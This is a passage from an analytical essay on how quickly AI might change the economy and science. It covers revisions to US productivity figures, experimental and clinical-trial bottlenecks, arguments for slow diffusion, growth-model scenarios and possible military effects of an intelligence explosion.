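These companies also employ few people. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers become ten times as productive, and each of them already produced five times as much value as an average worker. In an economy of about 160 million workers, output would rise by about 0.3%. Even that increase might not appear in the statistics, because national accounts generally value research a company does for its own use at cost. If the same researchers make ten times as many discoveries on the same budget, recorded output stays the same until the company sells something based on them.

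Official productivity figures also change after publication. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the first estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 3.6% is an annual rate, the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that on 8 December the Bureau raised this estimate to 4.9%, and its estimate of growth over the whole year from 2.1% to 2.4%. AI would add about the same 0.3 points by halving the time needed for 0.6% of all the hours Americans work. In March, the Bureau had already lowered its figures for hours worked in six consecutive quarters, which raised average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

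The higher figure is not a sign of takeoff either, because output per hour also grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, and the following year was unremarkable. As Batten points out in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, productivity growth picked up at the beginning of 2023, only weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to have started it. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) thinks the sustained growth may reflect a structural shift, but lists early effects of AI as only one possible reason, along with other efficiency gains and better allocation of workers.

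The productivity figures support only the narrow conclusion that AI had not transformed the US economy by autumn 2026. They don't show that takeoff in capability is slow, which would follow only if faster AI research quickly raised measured output. They are also weak evidence about the future speed of economic change. If an AI sector grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, total output can look normal until shortly before that sector dominates it. A test based on how quickly world output doubles, like Christiano's, would therefore detect the change late.

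### Faster ideas, slower experiments

Saving seven hours a week is useful, but a scientist who does 40 hours of work in 33 is only about 1.2 times as fast. The true gain may be smaller. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. Hall also notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

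About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. We would expect this if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. A laboratory that can test only ten hypotheses a year will still test ten if its scientists start producing fifty.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios, not forecasts, for how much AI could increase research output. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double if scientists made full use of AI's current abilities, and rise up to 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold limit means that about 6% of the work doesn't speed up. If half of a biologist's work has to happen at the bench, the limit is twofold.

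Drug development has a delay that is even harder to shorten. Suppose finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory takes five years, and human trials and approval take another seven. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, so the whole process is only 1.6 times faster. A trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years, however capable the AI that designed the drug.

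Better drugs could shorten some trials a little. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many patients, and doctors can recruit them sooner. But doctors still have to wait to see whether the benefit lasts and whether side effects appear.

AI could increase the number of new drugs much more than it shortens the wait for each one. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, often only after years of promising results. If AI chose better candidates and only six in ten failed, the same trials would produce four times as many drugs. In the example above, the extra drugs would start to arrive seven years later. For most of that time, anyone counting approvals would see nothing unusual and might conclude that AI had made little difference to medicine.

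A growing backlog of hypotheses also doesn't mean that science has stopped speeding up, because scientists can get more from each experiment by choosing better ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when ideas become abundant, scientists have to choose what to test by weighing how plausible an idea is, how much the test costs and how much uncertainty it would remove. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that AI can compare far more past results with competing hypotheses than a person can, and so help design a better next experiment. But the gain from better choices is limited. If one experiment in ten succeeds today, even perfect choices would produce only ten times as many successes from the same number of experiments.

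### The case for slow diffusion

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Diffusion depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

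Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same approvals, meetings and job descriptions may be making the same mistake.

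Diffusion is even slower where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it at a hospital. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test such tools on their own patients first, even if the tools score higher on benchmarks.

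*Could AI slow science?* extends the argument to research, saying that AI may not benefit science as a whole even if it benefits individual scientists. If every scientist writes twice as many papers but nobody has more time to read or check them, important results may become harder to find. The evidence on this is still thin. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, which fits the worry about more papers. But 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

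The strength of the argument depends on what kind of AI is diffusing. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* jointly with the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such AI will arrive, which neither the history of electricity nor current adoption figures can settle.

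### Could AI do the work of adopting AI?

AI may be able to do much of the work needed to adopt it, unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory. AI could connect old databases, rewrite procedures, train staff, test a medical tool on a hospital's past records and prepare the documents for a regulator. If these jobs are slow because skilled people are scarce, better AI would speed up diffusion as well as progress in capability.

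AI could also fit into existing organisations more easily than a new machine does. An AI worker that reads the same emails and uses the same software as its human colleagues doesn't need a new building. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads gives some idea of how quickly this can happen. But Anthropic is an unusually easy case, because it builds the tool, owns the data and can accept the risk of mistakes without asking anyone's permission.

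If established companies are slow to reorganise, new ones can start with AI and take their customers. But companies that start with 1% of an industry and double their sales every year need nearly seven years to take over all of it. This would be far faster than electrification, but time horizons would double more than twenty times in that time at their current pace.

Other delays have causes that extra AI workers wouldn't directly remove. A patient may want a human doctor, a professional body may protect its members' jobs, and a court may need a person to hold responsible. Some delays exist only because of a rule, which a government could change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator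 has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

To infer from past technologies that AI will spread slowly, we must also assume that people will keep doing most of the work of adoption, or that the obstacles have little to do with labour. Expecting AI to spread quickly requires assuming that it can do most of that work and that the people in charge will let it. The plausibility of these assumptions varies by industry. Software companies could change within a year or two of getting much better AI, while hospitals and courts could take a decade or more.

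### What growth models add

Growth models combine these differences between industries into an estimate for the whole economy. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of the economy's work *s* times as productive, and workers can move to whatever work still needs doing. If people want all goods and services in fixed proportions, output rises by the factor in Amdahl's law. If people instead spend a fixed share of their income on each, output rises by a factor of s^a, because they buy much more of whatever becomes cheaper. The table shows both results for *s* = 100.

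| Share of work affected | Growth in output with fixed proportions | Growth in output with fixed spending shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 90% | 9-fold | 63-fold |

History fits the first column better in at least some industries. Farming became enormously more productive, but people didn't eat that much more, so they now spend a smaller share of their income on food. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew the general lesson in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential work that is hard to improve can hold back growth even when everything else improves quickly.

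The speed of automation matters just as much. With fixed proportions, raising the affected share from 20% to 90% multiplies output by about 7.4. Output grows by 49% a year if this takes five years, and by about 7% a year if it takes thirty. Even 7% is much faster than growth in any rich country today. We can't use the model to judge which is more likely, because the speed of adoption is one of its inputs.

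Much of the disagreement between published models comes from such inputs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect just under 5% of the economy's work within ten years, with an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues got explosive growth in the simulation described earlier because they assumed full automation of software research and feedback between sectors. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of 2023 AI, so his estimate is reasonable if AI stays a modest tool, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can do most research.

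Reinvestment can matter even more once machines can do physical work, because they can then build more machines. If a robot factory produces half its own value each year and its owners reinvest half of that, it grows by 25% a year before wear and tear. If it produces its full value every month, reinvesting half makes it grow by 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year. Nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself without human labour, so the rate at which one could do so is a guess in any model that uses it.

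### Effects that don't wait for the economy

Some large changes require little adoption of AI. A government or company with much better AI than its rivals could use it for cyberattacks or weapons research even if hospitals and factories didn't change at all. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They also point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time.

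Slow institutions would make a fast takeoff of this kind more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast while people think at their normal speed. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

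Military technology can have physical limits too. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give governments more time to respond. But cyberattacks need no factories or clinical trials, so their effects could arrive years before AI has a clear effect on productivity figures.
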